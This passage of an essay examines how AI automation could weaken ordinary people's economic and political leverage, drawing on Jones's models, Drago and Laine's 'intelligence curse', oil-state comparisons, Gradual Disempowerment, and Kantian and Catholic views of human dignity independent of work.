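These results require the value of life to rise faster than consumption, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the model, the elasticity at today's American consumption is about 2.2 with a risk aversion of 2 and about 1.2 with logarithmic utility. Masterman and Viscusi's estimates are 0.55 and 1.0. If 0.55 is right, the value of life falls relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should accept more risk for the same percentage gain, the opposite of Jones's conclusion. However, the NBER Reporter (2013) describes research by Jones and Robert Hall on health spending, which has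 taken a growing share of output in every rich country with data. This is consistent with people valuing life more and more as they get richer, although ageing populations and generous insurance also raise health spending. Surveys that compare countries may also be a poor guide to what happens within one country as it grows.

In both of Jones's AI models, everyone shares in the growth. A worker whose pay collapses and who owns nothing would face the same risk of extinction but consume less. Poorer people are more willing to accept that risk only if they get a share of the growth.

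### The intelligence curse

How others treat a person also depends on what they can gain from that person. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can remove those in power by voting or revolting. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears.

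Suppose, for example, that a government spends $100,000 on educating a child, and the education raises the child's later earnings by $20,000 a year. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government collects an extra $6,000 a year for 40 years. At 3 per cent interest, that is worth about $139,000 when the child starts work, which is more than the education cost. If artificial workers cut the gain in earnings by 90 per cent, the extra tax is worth only about $14,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would close the school.

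Drago and Laine agree that parents may always want human teachers, a common reassurance, but parents without wages could not pay them, and the state would no longer have a financial reason to. Companies would likewise have less reason to offer good pay, parental leave or free meals, which they now use to attract workers they need.

Drago and Laine take the name from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. A government funded by oil has less need for educated, productive taxpayers. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Its oil will also run out eventually, which gives it some reason to develop other industries.

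They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil brings in about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to supply a share closer to oil's in those two countries, governments would depend less on people's work. That change alone would not show that governments had begun to neglect people; spending on schools and health care would also have to fall.

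### How oil states treat their people

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades afterwards. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

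Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference between the two countries to threats against their rulers. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s and had reason to win people over with clinics and schools. A ruler who feels safe can keep the money. Neither ruler relied on taxing his people's work, so dependence on that work cannot explain the difference.

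Norway used its oil wealth better still. It has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that have strong democratic institutions when AI arrives. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so it has never had to manage without its people's work.

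The Democratic Republic of Congo is a weaker example. It has enormous mineral wealth, and almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. It has also had decades of war and dictatorship. Minerals may have made both worse, but they are not the only cause.

The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument in another way. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work there, yet citizens receive most of the benefits. American slaveholders also depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and enslaved them for that reason. Being needed protects people mainly when they are free to refuse the work, and people whose work nobody needs can still do well if those in power have another reason to look after them.

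### Votes, soldiers and laws

Most retired people earn nothing, but rich democracies already spend a great deal on their pensions and health care, partly because retired people vote. Workers would keep the same voting power if their wages fell. Constitutions also give rights to people who pay no tax, courts can enforce those rights, and most voters would be appalled by a government that let the unemployed starve.

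Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these protections are weaker than they look because they also rely on people's work. In their account, people influence governments and companies openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because governments and companies depend on their work. A government needs workers whose output it can tax, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers and police to obey orders.

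A government's dependence on people is clearest in the army. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, especially if their own relatives are in it. Protesters can therefore succeed by making soldiers hesitate, without having to defeat them. Autonomous weapons would fire when ordered unless someone had designed them not to, and the government could use AI surveillance to find the organisers before the crowd gathered. Elections might continue, but a government that lost one could ignore the result with less risk.

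Law could change more slowly. Politicians already ask experts what a bill would do. If AI systems draft the bills, interpret them and advise the judges, people would still hold office but may no longer understand the laws well enough to object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power. Ministries and companies would hand over one task after another, because the machine did it better or because a rival had already handed it over.

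Benefits that replace wages could add to the problem. A worker whose employer treats her badly can look for another job, but a state that provides nearly all of everyone's income gains power over its citizens just as they lose the ability to withhold taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem by relying more on the state, which is itself under pressure.

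People could lose economic power in two ways. In the milder outcome, they would stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, much as some Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more art than ever but have little say in the countries around them. In the worse one, people could not afford land, energy or food, because machines could put them to more profitable use. The value of a statistical life would collapse in the worse outcome, but in the milder one it could reach record levels even as people lost control of their governments.

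The argument has gaps. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how each protection could fail but does not estimate how likely that is or how long it would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress might well be interrupted. Millions of people who had lost their pay could still vote for some time, and they could vote to tax AI companies, slow automation or keep weapons under human command. Companies would lobby against this, but they have lost such fights before, for example over child labour.

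Drago and Laine also rely on votes. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and they doubt that the threat of revolt, which worked in Oman, would work against a state with AI surveillance and drones. Timing therefore matters. Norway had its institutions before it had oil, and people who want guarantees are in a better position to demand them while employers and governments still need their work.

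### Worth without work

None of these incentives determines what people owe one another. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's 1785 distinction between price and dignity fits artificial workers closely. He wrote that a thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, while a person has dignity, which is above any price and has no equivalent. A machine that bakes as well as a baker is an equivalent for the baker's work, so it can set a price on that work, but it is not an equivalent for the person who does it.

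The view that a person's worth depends on their earnings is hard to defend. It implies that a baby is worth only what it is expected to earn, and that someone too disabled to work is worth nothing. A translator would lose worth on the day a company released a better translation program, although nothing about the translator had changed. Someone could reply that people are worth what they contribute, paid or not. That would account for the worth of a parent who stays at home, but not that of a man in a coma, even though hospitals care for him too.

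Catholic teaching reaches a similar position on religious grounds. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII set out the Church's response to industrial capitalism. Leo XIII held that an employer must pay enough for a frugal worker to live on, even if the worker is desperate enough to agree to less. John Paul II later wrote in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that work exists for people and not people for work. On this view, people are worth no less when their wages fall to the price of the electricity that runs an artificial worker, though a society that leaves them to live on such wages may deserve criticism.

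Such principles help people only if someone acts on them. But they give voters and judges a reason to protect others that, unlike a financial reason, does not weaken as wages fall.

Work also gives many people a sense of being useful, which dividends would not replace. Restrepo concludes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, but that in a fully automated one "we would not be missed." In the earlier example of his model, all human skill is equivalent to 1,000 units of compute. If data centres hold another 1,000 units, output falls by a quarter when half of the workers stay at home. If data centres hold 99,000, it falls by only half a per cent, so people could be well paid and still know that their absence would barely affect output.

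But a regular customer may miss a particular waiter even if his absence makes no difference to the economy. The half a per cent also covers only what people are paid to produce. A grandfather who looks after his grandchildren every afternoon earns no wage and adds nothing to national output, but his family would notice the first day he didn't come.
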